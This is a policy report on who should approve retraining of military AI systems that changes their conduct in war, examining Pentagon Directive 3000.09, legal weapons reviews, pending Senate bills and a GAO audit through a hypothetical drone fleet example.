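# Joint approval by civilian officials, military lawyers and commanders of changes to military AI behaviour

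## Who would approve what when a military AI is retrained

Under joint approval, civilian officials, military lawyers and commanders would all have to consent before engineers retrain a military AI system in a way that changes its conduct in war. Retraining means any further training of an existing model, whether or not forces already use it, including fine-tuning on new examples. It can change the model's disposition, or settled tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as how readily it treats an uncertain object as a target. No armed force appears to have adopted joint approval for retraining, so evidence on how it might work has to come from similar arrangements, including legal reviews of new weapons, the orders that govern when soldiers may fire, and shared controls on nuclear weapons.

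Autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, are becoming part of ordinary military planning. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in April 2026 that they would be a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare*. Caine also argued that government procurement, designed for fixed hardware, works badly for software that changes continually.

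### A hypothetical drone fleet

Suppose an air force operates several hundred armed drones of this sort. The drones now decline to engage in 30% of ambiguous scenes, such as when a pickup truck may be carrying either fighters or farm workers. Commanders report that enemy vehicles are escaping and ask engineers to cut that rate to 10%. The engineers retrain the model and send the new version to every drone.

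The model inside each drone is a large mathematical function. It takes in sensor data and produces numbers that determine what the drone does, such as a score for how likely an object is to be a military vehicle. The model's weights, which are millions or billions of internal settings, determine what output it produces from a given input. To retrain the model, engineers collect scenes and pair each with the response they now want. They run a scene through the model, measure how far the output is from the wanted response, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the model produces the wanted response more often in the training scenes and, if all goes well, in new scenes that resemble them. Nobody has to write an instruction such as "when in doubt, fire". The new tendency is encoded in slightly different weights, and the same adjustments can also change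 behaviour that nobody meant to change.

An approver who knows only that the rate of holding fire in ambiguous scenes will fall from 30% to 10% cannot tell how many decisions will change or how many of the new strikes will be wrong. In 1,000 such scenes, the old fleet holds fire 300 times and the new fleet 100 times. If the new model holds fire only where the old one also did, 200 outcomes change, all from holding fire to firing. At the other extreme, the new model holds fire only where the old one would have fired, and 400 outcomes change, with 300 new engagements and 100 new refusals. Even if the change is simply 200 extra engagements, the results depend on what they hit. If 90% strike real military targets, the change adds 180 correct strikes and 20 wrong ones; if only 60% do, it adds 120 and 80.

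### Why this resembles a standing order

A software repair restores behaviour that everybody already wanted. An engineer who fixes a fault that freezes the drones' cameras, for example, makes no choice about the use of force. The hypothetical retraining does involve such a choice, because somebody has decided that a working fleet should be less cautious. Human pilots would receive the same decision as a standing order, a lasting instruction to every unit on how to treat doubtful targets.

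Retraining can also change the rule a civilian agency applies in practice while the written rule stays the same. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with public agencies that use AI, gives the example of a model that relied heavily on work history in its official determinations and, after retraining, relies on medical evidence instead. For weapons, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that once retraining changes a system's behaviour after its legal review, the system in use is no longer the one the lawyers reviewed, and the duty to review a new weapon should arise again.

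Retraining goes further than an order because every drone in the fleet receives identical weights, so the whole force changes together and no one in the ranks can object, whereas pilots interpret an order in different ways and sometimes question it. Retraining is also harder to oversee. An order has an author, a date and a text that a lawyer can read in minutes, but a retrained model comes with a dataset and some test results.

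In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that by the time a system requests human approval for a strike, its software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the human little choice. They would build the commander's intent into the system beforehand, as constraints and weightings, so that authority moves to "the design and calibration of decision environments". If they are right, whoever approves the retraining holds much of the power that used to come from giving orders. They treat setting those constraints as part of command authority and give lawyers and civilian officials no separate vote on it.

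Much retraining, however, is close to repair. The US Navy uses underwater drones to hunt for mines, and it has awarded Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million for software that trains and updates the drones' detection models. Stone (2026) reported in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* that teaching the drones to recognise a new type of mine could once take up to six months, and the company says it now takes days. The Navy can also send new models to the drones remotely when they surface, according to gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy*. Teaching a model to recognise a new mine does not change anyone's policy on the use of force. Requiring civilian officials, military lawyers and commanders to approve every such update could use up the time the software saves.

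Any workable rule therefore needs a test for which changes require approval. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that public agencies follow extra procedures only for "material" changes, meaning those that significantly affect outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. US defence policy has no settled equivalent. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for review after model updates but does not define a "substantial" update.

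The department's rules for buying software have a similar gap. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) applied the planning documents those rules require to two imaginary systems, a targeting AI and a flight-planning program. The rules worked well enough for the flight planner. For the targeting AI, they supported monitoring after delivery but lacked clear triggers for retraining and for fresh authorisation afterwards. Lugo and Davis warn that an office might then treat material changes to a model as "ordinary software updates". One analyst made all the judgements, on invented cases, so the study identifies a gap in the written rules but cannot show how often it affects real offices.

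### Orders, targets and refusals

Retraining can change how a system assesses targets, how it weighs orders, and when it refuses to act. Approving each of these changes requires a different kind of judgement.

Judging targets is a recognition task. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The natural fix is to retrain it on desert images, and engineers can check the result because each test image either shows a military vehicle or does not.

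There is no list of correct answers for how a military AI should weigh its orders. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, imagine a drone modelled on Hugh Thompson, the US helicopter pilot who in 1968 landed during the My Lai massacre and confronted the officer whose soldiers were killing Vietnamese villagers. The drone would weigh the aim of destroying the enemy and protecting friendly forces against the aim of protecting non-combatants, and tell the unit which should come first. They class such a system by how much discretion it has among goals and by how free the humans are to ignore it. A system with little discretion is a tool, one with more is a coach, and one that soldiers cannot disregard is an enforcer. Retraining could give a drone more discretion, and so turn it from a tool into a coach, without any new parts.

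A refusal occurs when a system receives an instruction, or meets a situation its mission covers, and does not act. According to *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), deliberate refusal requires a machine that can carry out commands and work out which ones to reject, and a chain of command through which the user can override its objection. When one of the drones holds fire, its refusal is in effect a request for a second opinion if an operator can overrule it, but is final if the drone is out of radio contact. Some existing systems work in this general way. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes automated warnings that pause an engagement when they detect signs of risk to civilians.

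Armed forces have reasons both to keep refusals and to remove them. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) found that language models refused up to 98.2% of a set of realistic soldiers' questions that veterans had chosen as likely to provoke refusal, and they want military models that never refuse. But some refusals uphold the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports tests in which most models of the time refused more than 90% of requests that plainly broke the laws of war, and warns that this behaviour is fragile. Anyone asked to approve "fewer refusals" would need to know which refusals the change would remove.

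The fall from 30% to 10% could happen in any of the three ways. Suppose the model gives the pickup truck a 70% chance of being a military vehicle, and the drones fire only at 80% or above. Better training images might raise the estimate to 85%, so that the drone fires because the model has become better at recognising vehicles. Engineers might instead train the model to put more weight on an order to stop a convoy, which would lower the threshold to 65% whenever headquarters has reported a convoy nearby. Or they might lower the threshold to 65% everywhere, so that the drone fires with as much doubt as before. In a real network these quantities are rarely so separate, and one batch of training examples can change all of them. The first change is mainly a question of accuracy, while the other two concern how much risk to bystanders the force will accept.

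### What each party answers for

Civilian officials, meaning ministers and the people they appoint, are responsible for policy and accountable to the electorate, either directly or through the elected leader who chose them. For the drone fleet, they would have to decide whether the country accepts more strikes on doubtful targets in this war, given the risk that those strikes would widen it.

Military lawyers are responsible for legality. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to take feasible steps to verify targets, and to hold back when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military gain. Military lawyers may be uniformed officers or civilian employees, and the US Defense Department has both, so a panel of one official, one lawyer and one commander could have either a civilian or a military majority.

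Commanders answer for the mission and for the lives of their troops. They know best what harm a missed target can do, because a vehicle that escapes today may shell their soldiers tomorrow. Their duties overlap with the lawyers' field, since US law requires them to give lawful orders and respect the laws of war. They also work under rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when, where and against whom they may use force. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that these rules may restrict force more tightly than the law does, for policy or military reasons. A fleet that holds fire in 30% of ambiguous scenes and one that holds fire in 10% might therefore both be lawful. Lawyers can rule out unlawful options but have no legal basis for choosing among the lawful ones.

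The engineers who know how the model was trained would not be among the three approvers, who would all depend on what those engineers test and disclose. Where a company owns the model, even the ministry may not get enough information. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the Pentagon has access to the data it needs to examine vendors' proprietary systems and monitor their performance.

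### Approval, advice and civilian control

An approver can veto a change. An adviser can object, but someone else can overrule the objection. A person who is only informed of the decision has no formal part in making it. In many existing arrangements that look joint, one person decides and several advise.

Vetoes favour whatever is already in place. If the lawyer refuses the drone change, the fleet continues to hold fire in 30% of ambiguous scenes, and commanders miss targets. In the reverse case, the fleet already holds fire in only 10% of such scenes and has killed civilians, and the defence minister wants it retrained to be more cautious. The joint approval rule that lets a lawyer restrain an over-eager commander would also let a commander refuse this change and block the policy of an elected government.

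Civilian control is the principle that elected leaders, and the civilians they appoint, decide how the state uses armed force, and the military carries out their decisions. It rests on accountability much more than on superior wisdom, because voters can dismiss a government but not a general. In *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security*, the public delegates authority to the government, which delegates the use of force to the military. Former US defence secretaries and chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, in an open letter published by War on the Rocks in September 2022, called civilian control part of the foundation of American democracy and added that it operates under the constitution and the rule of law, which gives lawyers a role too. In *How Democracies Control the Military*, quoted in E-International Relations' *Fighting the Experts*, the historian Kohn (1997) set a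 demanding test, that civilians must "frame the alternatives and define the discussion, as well as make the final choice". A minister fails that test if commanders prepare only one retraining plan for the minister to sign, or if a commander can veto the minister's choice. Theories of civilian control start from this principle but differ on how much room to leave to military expertise.

The cases below examine what civilian officials, military lawyers and commanders can each competently judge about a retrained model from the evidence engineers can supply, and what happens to control and responsibility when all three must agree. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls for one identifiable accountable officer for each function that a military hands to AI. Three approvers might check one another's work, or each might review the change less carefully because two others have signed. After a wrongful strike,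 none of the three might be held accountable.

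## The Pentagon's joint review of autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department already requires two civilian under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, to approve certain autonomous weapons before the military builds or fields them. Any one of the three can stop a weapon by refusing. The department first issued this rule, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023.

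This senior review is the existing process closest to joint approval. However, its drafters designed it for weapons, and it covers retraining only as one way of modifying a weapon. Neither lawyers nor the commanders whose forces would use the weapon have a vote.

### Which weapons need the review

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons whose operators can watch an attack and stop it, as long as the weapon could also continue without them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not. An operator who sends one of the hypothetical drones after a convoy already visible on a screen has selected the target, while one who sends it up a valley to attack any military trucks it finds has left the selection to the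 drone. Because the drones can select targets themselves, they count as autonomous even when operators select every target.

The definition of "autonomous weapons" determines which weapons go to the three approvers, and people in the field dispute it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls this lack of agreement a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons and argues for updating the existing definitions.

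Some technologies fall outside the directive altogether. They include cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and any system that is not a weapon. Other weapons must meet the directive's standards for design and testing but do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles;
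- operator-supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by engaging only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The drone fleet fits none of these exemptions, because it searches for vehicles with people in them. The headquarters software that ranks targets for human officers would not need the senior review, either because it is not a weapon or because a person still selects each target. Engineers could retrain that software to rank doubtful targets higher without the three approvers' agreement, even though this might affect more strikes than a change to the drones.

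Combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region of the world, must make sure that nobody, without specific approval, uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that would make it need review. If a gun on a base shoots down incoming rockets under an operator's supervision, for example, a commander needs that approval before having it reprogrammed to fire on approaching people.

### Who approves, and what they must find

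The review takes place twice. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman must approve a weapon before formal development, which for most programmes begins after the preliminary design review. For the second review, before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use by any route, so a service cannot avoid the second review by using a prototype in combat. The service that wants the weapon submits the request to the policy under secretary's office.

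At the first stage, the three approvers must verify seven things, four of them about the weapon's design. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask for further instructions. Its method of choosing and engaging targets must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The design must also make failures less likely and less serious, including those an enemy might cause by hacking. The approvers must also verify that the service has plans for realistic testing and for following the department's ethical principles for AI, and that it has completed a preliminary legal review.

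The second stage has similar requirements but asks for results instead of plans. Tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it. Operators need adequate training and controls they can readily understand. Lawyers must have completed a full legal review. The service must have a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could lead to failures. It must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The approvers therefore know when they approve the weapon that its behaviour will change.

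None of the findings includes a figure for how cautious a weapon should be. The directive describes minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging in order to achieve the lowest possible risk. Unintended engagements include harm to bystanders beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. When approvers sign, they implicitly make a policy judgement about whether the drone fleet's extra strikes would include an acceptable number of mistakes.

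Each of the three approvers has to verify the whole list. The directive does not assign the safety findings to the research under secretary or the risk to bystanders to the policy under secretary, although their offices have different expertise. In practice, a policy official may well accept the engineers' view of the test results, and the engineers may assume that someone else has considered the risk to civilians.

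A working group helps the approvers. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the General Counsel (the department's top civilian lawyer), the Chief Digital and AI Officer, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (who oversees realistic weapons testing) and several parts of the Joint Staff. The chairman's legal counsel also has a seat, and both legal offices serve as advisers.

Lawyers can still delay a weapon, because the approvers cannot make the required findings until a legal review is complete. The services are also allowed to support only weapons consistent with applicable law. However, a lawyer who considers a weapon lawful but unwise can only try to persuade the people who vote.

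Commanders have even less formal influence over the decision. The Vice Chairman brings a senior officer's judgement but does not command forces in the field. The combatant commanders can pass their needs up through the Chairman, and once a weapon arrives they must use it in line with its approval. If the weapon kills the wrong people, investigators will look first at the commander and operators who used it, even though they took no part in the vote.

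Civilians hold two of the three votes, but approval must be unanimous. The Vice Chairman, a military officer, can block a weapon that both under secretaries want, and the directive has no procedure for breaking a deadlock. This is compatible with civilian control because the officer's refusal is not final. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, a civilian, can waive the review in an emergency. The Deputy Secretary also issued the directive, so civilian leaders can withdraw the vetoes it gives the approvers.

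### When retraining requires a new review

Under the Department of Defense directive, a variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the original's "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved".

The difference must therefore be substantial and take the weapon beyond the earlier approval. The directive does not define "substantial", but its reference to scope gives the word some content, because officials can compare the new weapon with the approval document. It also gives whoever drafts that document a great deal of influence. If the first approval covers armed drones that attack military vehicles in a certain region, with models that engineers update as needed, almost any retraining would stay within it. Very little retraining would be possible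 under an approval that specifies the model version, the minimum confidence for firing and the expected rate of holding fire.

The meaning of "algorithms" is also open to argument, but the rule makes much more sense if the word covers a model's weights. The clause is meant to catch changes in what a weapon does, and retraining changes the function that turns sensor data into a decision to fire. Engineers sometimes use "algorithm" for the training procedure or the structure of a network, and neither has to change when they retrain a model. A programme office that wanted to avoid a review could therefore claim that new weights are not a new algorithm.

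In the drone example, the fleet still hunts the same vehicles in the same country against the same enemy. Four of the five items in the clause are unchanged, and the answer depends on the algorithms alone. The clause treats the three ways of making the fleet hold fire less often differently:

- Better training images make the model more accurate, and the firing threshold stays where it was. Most officials would place this within the original approval.
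- Engineers lower the threshold only when headquarters has reported a convoy nearby. The weapon now weighs orders differently, which gives a strong argument for a new review if the approvers had examined how it chose targets.
- Engineers lower the threshold everywhere. In engineering terms this could be a change to a single number, and an office could easily record it as a routine update. Its effect on bystanders may be the largest of the three.

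The text clearly requires a new review of the retrained drones only if the first approval specified their level of caution in measurable terms. There is a good argument for requiring one even if it did not. The approvers had to verify that the design accounted for risks to non-targets, and they did so for a fleet that held fire in 30% of ambiguous scenes. Their finding does not obviously hold for a fleet that holds fire in 10%. A programme office could reply that the approvers accepted a type of weapon and its method of choosing targets, and that neither has changed. Both readings are defensible, so the outcome would depend on who decides.

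The service that owns the weapon makes that decision first. It can ask the working group whether a change needs senior approval, but the group gives advice only when a service or agency requests it. Department guidance must require officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt because of its type, such as a supervised defensive gun. The directive has no matching requirement when officials decide that a modified weapon is still covered by its old approval, so an office could classify the drone retraining as minor without having to record the decision.

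The clause guards against gradual change. Engineers might lower the rate at which a weapon holds fire from 30% to 10% in five steps of four percentage points, each too small to look substantial. Because each update is compared with the weapon that was approved, not with the previous version, the fifth should count as a fall of 20 points. This works only if someone keeps the approved model, or at least its test results, and measures each new version against it.

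A variant that needs a new review must go through both stages, and the approvers have no deadline. The same rules apply to changes that make a weapon more cautious, which can be just as substantial. Drones that had killed civilians would have to keep flying with the old model until all the approvers agreed to the new one, unless a commander grounded the drones or the Deputy Secretary granted a waiver.

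More changes require testing than require approval. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives machine learning as an example of something that can alter a weapon's operating state and so require new tests.

A more aggressive drone could pass those tests. Its self-destruct switch, geographic limits and link to the operator might all work as before while it fires at more doubtful targets. Another provision of the directive might help. It covers the state transition matrix, which describes how a weapon can move between operating states such as searching, tracking and attacking. Changes to the matrix "may require" new operational tests of the whole weapon. Lowering the threshold makes the drone move more readily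 from tracking to attacking, so the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could order a full retest. Those tests would show how the fleet's behaviour had changed, but the director has no vote on whether the change is acceptable.

### Waivers and the record so far

Any of the four officials who take part in the two stages can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". An official who wants a weapon approved can therefore seek a waiver if a colleague refuses. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver may last. Even with a waiver, the services must still test their weapons and conduct legal reviews.

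A waiver leaves the decision to civilians but removes the check that three separate approvals provide. In response, Congress has required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days after a waiver, under a statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §130g*. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. A weapon could be used in combat for a month before the committees learned of the waiver, and this provision gives them no power to cancel it.

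According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must also tell the congressional committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress has since required the annual report to include legal reviews, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. None of these duties specifically covers a decision that a retrained weapon needs no new review. In a fleet that engineers update often, such decisions would probably be far more common than waivers.

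By 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, the department had not required any weapon to go through the senior review. It does not appear to have said publicly since then whether any weapon has done so. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. Several explanations fit this record. The services may have built only weapons that qualify for an exemption, they may have avoided proposing others because they expected a difficult review, or the department may have kept its reviews secret.

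The senior review shows that a defence ministry can write a rule that gives several reviewers a veto and keep it in place for more than a decade. It provides no public evidence on how long approval takes, how often a reviewer refuses, or whether three reviewers find problems that one would miss.

### The October 2026 audit

A recent audit gives indirect evidence of whether the department does what its AI policies require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The report covers "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. This is relevant to the senior review because the approvers must find that a weapon's use of AI will be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its 2022 plan for putting them into practice.

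That plan divides the work into 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and AI Officer provides central guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. GAO found that the officer's organisation had problems with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the officer define the roles and meeting schedule of the forum where the department is supposed to settle Responsible AI issues. By February 2026, the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told GAO that the department reported 378 uses of AI that month.

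GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that respondents for four projects said none of the project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. Respondents for three projects were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that three of the projects included weapons, with functions such as recognising targets and seeing through camouflage.

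Ten selected projects cannot show how common these problems are, and the survey concerned general guidelines, not the senior review. But the answers on monitoring matter for retraining, because a service that does not track a model's outputs will struggle to tell whether a retrained version behaves differently from the approved one.

The Pentagon has also changed what it means by "responsible" AI without changing the directive. GAO describes a January 2026 strategy from the Secretary of Defense that put speed first and said Responsible AI should use models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. An approver who certifies a weapon as consistent with the department's approach to responsible AI may now be certifying something different from what the directive's drafters meant in 2023.

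A reorganisation has also weakened one of the advisers, the Chief Digital and AI Officer. The officer used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary, but GAO reports that in August 2025 the department moved the post under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The officer's representative still sits on the working group for the senior review, but now works under the Under Secretary, one of the approvers the group advises.

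### A new directive and the Senate's proposals

The Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the same approvers and waiver in March, but the directive may soon change. Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 later required a new version by early September 2026, though no report of its release had appeared by early December. Because the review exists only as department policy, a new directive could add approvers, remove them or end the review.

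Congress could prevent this by writing the review into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as broadly supportive of autonomous weapons, since it would tell the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would also require ways for humans to supervise and stop these weapons, records of how they select targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. It would bar AI and autonomous systems from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the bill's standard that commanders must exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force.

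The Arms Control Association's account leaves unclear whether the committee's text would require joint approval. It says the text would codify the review in the 2023 directive, which has three approvers at each stage. It also says the text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but that bill has only one approver.

Under the Coons–Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering alone would verify a weapon before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding, after consulting the Vice Chairman. The Vice Chairman would advise instead of approve, and the Under Secretary for Policy would lose the vote. The change would end any danger of a military veto over civilian leaders. It would also leave a civilian technology official to decide how much risk to bystanders the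 country should accept, and remove the civilian responsible for policy from that decision.

The bill is looser than the directive on modifications in that it would count a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified too, without listing the kinds of change that make a variant different. But it is stricter about time, because each verification would expire after three years, whereas approvals under the directive have no expiry date. A regular deadline would force officials to look again at a fleet that had changed in small steps. Three years is still a long time for software. If engineers retrained the drones once a month, the fleet would go through 36 versions between reviews.

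The bill would also let the research under secretary, the sole approver, waive the updated legal review for a weapon that the department was deploying in response to a real conflict or for a compelling national interest. It oddly allows a temporary waiver "for longer than one year". Under the directive, by contrast, an approver who wants to skip the senior review has to ask a superior, and the services must still conduct legal reviews.

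One provision of the bill would exempt certain weapons that no human continuously monitors if the Secretary of Defense had reviewed them and found them safer and more reliable than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The Secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This is a form of joint approval by the executive and the legislature, and it gives no role to lawyers or commanders.

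Senator Mark Kelly's bill S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would give the decision to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who would have to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before the military could field it. Independent testers would first try to defeat the weapon by jamming it, deceiving it and cutting its communications. The bill contains no waiver. To be certified, a weapon would have to be tested for safety and reliability, "including retesting following any significant software update". That phrase would cover much retraining, but the bill does not define "significant" or state clearly that the director must certify a fielded weapon again after the retest.

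A test director is well placed to judge whether the retrained drones recognise trucks more accurately, but much less qualified to judge whether the country should accept more strikes on doubtful targets. The director's office may also lack the staff for the work. The committee's text gives the office a large role in checking autonomous weapons too, and the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

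| | Who approves before fielding | What happens after a modification | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman, who must all agree | New review if the change is substantial and falls outside the earlier approval | The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need |
| Coons–Reed bill | The research under secretary, after consulting the Vice Chairman | No new review for a "substantially similar" variant; verification expires after three years | The research under secretary can waive the updated legal review |
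| Kelly bill | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Retesting after a significant software update | None |

The Arms Control Association reports that the committee also adopted large parts of Kelly's proposal, which has a companion version in the House. The committee sent its defence bill to the full Senate as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) on 15 June. One section sets policy for acquiring autonomous weapons and another covers human oversight of the use of force. Earlier that month, the House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version of the bill, which would require an update to the department's policy on autonomous systems.

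Both chambers have to pass their bills, agree on a compromise and send it to the president before any of this becomes law, according to MeriTalk. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* reports that Congress was still weighing what to include in the defence bill on 3 December 2026. The department's own directive therefore remained the basis for the senior review.

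### Approval by level of risk in Britain

Under JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, riskier systems need approval from more senior people. The American directive instead sorts weapons by type, and then by how much they differ from what was previously approved.

The British principle is attractive for retraining. The most senior officials could decide on the lower firing threshold because more bystanders might die, even if engineers had changed only one number. A junior official could still approve an update that taught an underwater drone to recognise a new mine. But somebody has to rate the risk first. If the team that wants the retraining also rates the risk, it can keep the decision away from senior officials by calling the risk low, much as an American programme office can by calling a change insubstantial.

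## Military lawyers and the legal review of weapons that learn

In a legal weapons review, a lawyer examines, before any forces use a weapon, whether its use would break international law. US policy requires this review for every new or modified weapon, autonomous or not, so it covers far more weapons than the Pentagon's senior review. A lawyer is also more likely to examine a retrained model through this review than through any other existing procedure.

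### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the duty most clearly. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States and Israel are not bound by the treaty because they have not joined it, but both review their weapons under national policy.

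Goussac and Liivoja argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) that the duty also follows from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, in which states promise to respect the laws of war and ensure respect for them. Article 36 covers new weapons before they enter service. Article 1 has no such limits, so it is much better suited to a model that changes during use. It also covers headquarters software that ranks targets for human officers, even though some lawyers do not consider such software a weapon or a means of warfare.

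Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the results. According to a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019), the committee that drafted Article 36 did not regard a state's finding as binding internationally. Few states disclose how they conduct reviews, according to *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper from the Asser Institute, an international law centre in The Hague. Outsiders therefore learn about reviews and retraining mostly from written rules and legal scholarship.

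In the United States, Defense Department directives require weapons to undergo legal review by an authorised attorney. Two Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the system in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. The Army's National Security Law Division, a headquarters office, reviews weapons for the Judge Advocate General, the service's top uniformed lawyer. The Army may not field a weapon until that review is complete.

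### What the reviewer asks and receives

An American reviewer asks whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category, such as poison. If the weapon passes, the reviewer considers how forces plan to use it and may recommend limits on its use, extra training or particular rules of engagement.

The hypothetical drones would probably pass all three tests before and after retraining. They carry ordinary missiles, and a weapon is inherently indiscriminate only if nobody can direct it at a specific military target. A fleet that holds fire in 10% of ambiguous scenes makes more mistakes than one that holds fire more often, but its operators can still direct it at military vehicles. The retraining would matter mainly for the limits on use. A reviewer might have accepted the original fleet near villages but want the retrained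 one kept to open desert. Goussac and Liivoja recommend that reviews of military AI generally set such limits, because its lawfulness depends more on the circumstances of use than on the design.

The reviewer has to foresee what the weapon will do in normal use. For a conventional missile, the evidence includes test results such as accuracy and error rates. For an AI system, much of the evidence belongs to the company that built it. Goussac and Liivoja list several obstacles to getting it, including trade secrets, worries about liability, classification and a shortage of reviewers with the technical knowledge to ask for it. The state still has the legal duty to review the weapon.

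### When a change requires a fresh review

States describe the trigger for a new review differently. Kwik quotes the rules of Britain, Australia and Belgium from documents dated 2016 to 2018, and McKee and Colclough summarise the US Army's regulation. The last column shows how each rule applies to the drones.

| | What requires a new review | The drones retrained to hold fire less often |
|---|---|---|
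| US Army | A modification in the field that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or expected effects | Required if the extra strikes are a substantial change in effects |
| Britain | Any change in a system's use or capability | Probably required, though an office could say that the drones can do nothing new |
| Australia | Adaptations and modifications of existing weapons | Required if new weights count as a modification |
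| Belgium | Relevant new information after the review | Required if tests or field reports reveal relevant new behaviour |

The Army's wording suits retraining better than the corresponding clause for the senior review. A programme office could dispute whether new weights are a new algorithm, but it would find it harder to argue that the expected effects are unchanged when the retrained system makes 200 extra engagements in every 1,000 ambiguous scenes.

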